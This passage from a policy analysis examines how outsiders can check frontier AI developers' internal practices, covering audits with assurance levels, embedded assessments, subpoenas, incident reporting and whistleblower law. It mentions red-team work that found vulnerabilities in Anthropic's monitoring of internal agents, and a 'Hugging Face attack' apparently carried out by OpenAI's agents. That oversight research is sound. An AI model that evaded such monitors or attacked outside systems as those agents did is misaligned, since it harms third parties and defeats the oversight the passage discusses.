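Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that a company can face consequences for breaking a public promise. California's case against OpenAI supports this. The state alleges that the company's assurances about monitoring and isolation were misleading, and without those assurances it would have had less evidence that OpenAI misled anyone. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law, along with any profits from the alleged violations.

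The reply weakens the fourth premise more than the third, because a company risks little by breaking a promise until somebody discovers the breach. California's investigation followed an attack on another company, which had strong reasons to report it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might have had no reason to compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises.

The risk of being sued can also make companies less open. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a passage in Anthropic's share prospectus about harms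 too large for the insurance industry to cover. Both are predictions rather than promises. If such statements help plaintiffs win, companies may publish fewer of them, leaving researchers with less evidence of which risks developers take seriously.

### How outsiders could check internal acts

#### Audits

An auditor with access to confidential records could compare what a company does internally with its policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system in which auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would look at the whole organisation, including AI systems it uses only internally, because harm can occur without a public release.

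The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 represents the best of current practice. Auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers more of the organisation. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
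- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would provide still more assurance, but neither is feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A news report that a company "passed an audit" means little unless it gives the audit's assurance level. An AAL-1 audit can catch an honest mistake, but a company determined to mislead might still pass.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as models and software change, so they want findings to expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold. They also worry that companies that choose and pay their own auditors can shop for lenient ones, so they propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a separate body to oversee the auditors.

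#### Embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent projects that gave outsiders access closer to an employee's. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A yes-or-no indicator would have recorded only that Anthropic monitors its agents, so these findings would not have changed it.

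In the second project, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their findings are more independent than OpenAI's own account, but they are not an audit of the company.

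Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could ask for narrow redactions of sensitive material, but the evaluator would control the text and say whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Continuous assessment would be harder for a company to prepare for than a three-week visit. It would also expose trade secrets to outsiders, so the paper suggests supervising evaluators and limiting what they can take off the premises.

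Amodei has said that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. These promises also concern what companies do internally, although outsiders will be able to see whether reports appear.

#### Regulators, incident reports and whistleblowers

Regulators can demand records that a company would rather not share. The California Department of Justice announced at the end of September that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to California's complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, getting useful evidence through a subpoena can take months and a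 lawsuit.

Mandatory incident reports could show a regulator that something has gone wrong before it starts an investigation, but only if the reporting threshold is low enough. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack serious enough to meet SB 53's threshold. A count of SB 53 reports would therefore have left out that attack, the best-known AI security incident of the year. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

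Employees can reveal what a written report omits, such as pressure to finish tests before a launch. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. It also requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. The protection covers reports to the authorities and within the company, so it wouldn't clearly cover someone who described a rushed test to a newspaper. It also leaves out many employees because they don't work on these risks.

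#### What is in force

By early December 2026, governments had more power to punish broken promises than to check routinely whether companies were keeping them.

| Check | In force or already done | Promised, proposed or not yet in effect |
|---|---|---|
| External audits | EU code signatories must arrange independent external evaluations of models; California requires no audit | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028; six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December |
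| Embedded assessments | Two short projects, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic has promised a continuing arrangement and OpenAI employee-like access |
| Regulators' powers | California can issue subpoenas, sue and seek penalties | California officials propose state safety standards and a power to order emergency shutdowns |
| Incident reports | SB 53 requires reports above its threshold | California officials propose broader reporting |
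| Whistleblowers | SB 53 protects some employees | |

The California proposals come from a report announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would also require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, which would need new legislation. The state has already enacted two narrower laws, SB 813 on organisations that verify AI systems and AB 1405 on a public registry of AI auditors, and the governor has told agencies to speed up work on both. The registry will help companies and the public find auditors, but it doesn't require developers to give auditors access.

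Stan reports voluntary deadlines that will let researchers record in January whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor. To treat the result as evidence about what a company does internally, researchers will also need to know which commitments the auditor checked, what access the company gave and whether the auditor could publish an unfavourable finding.
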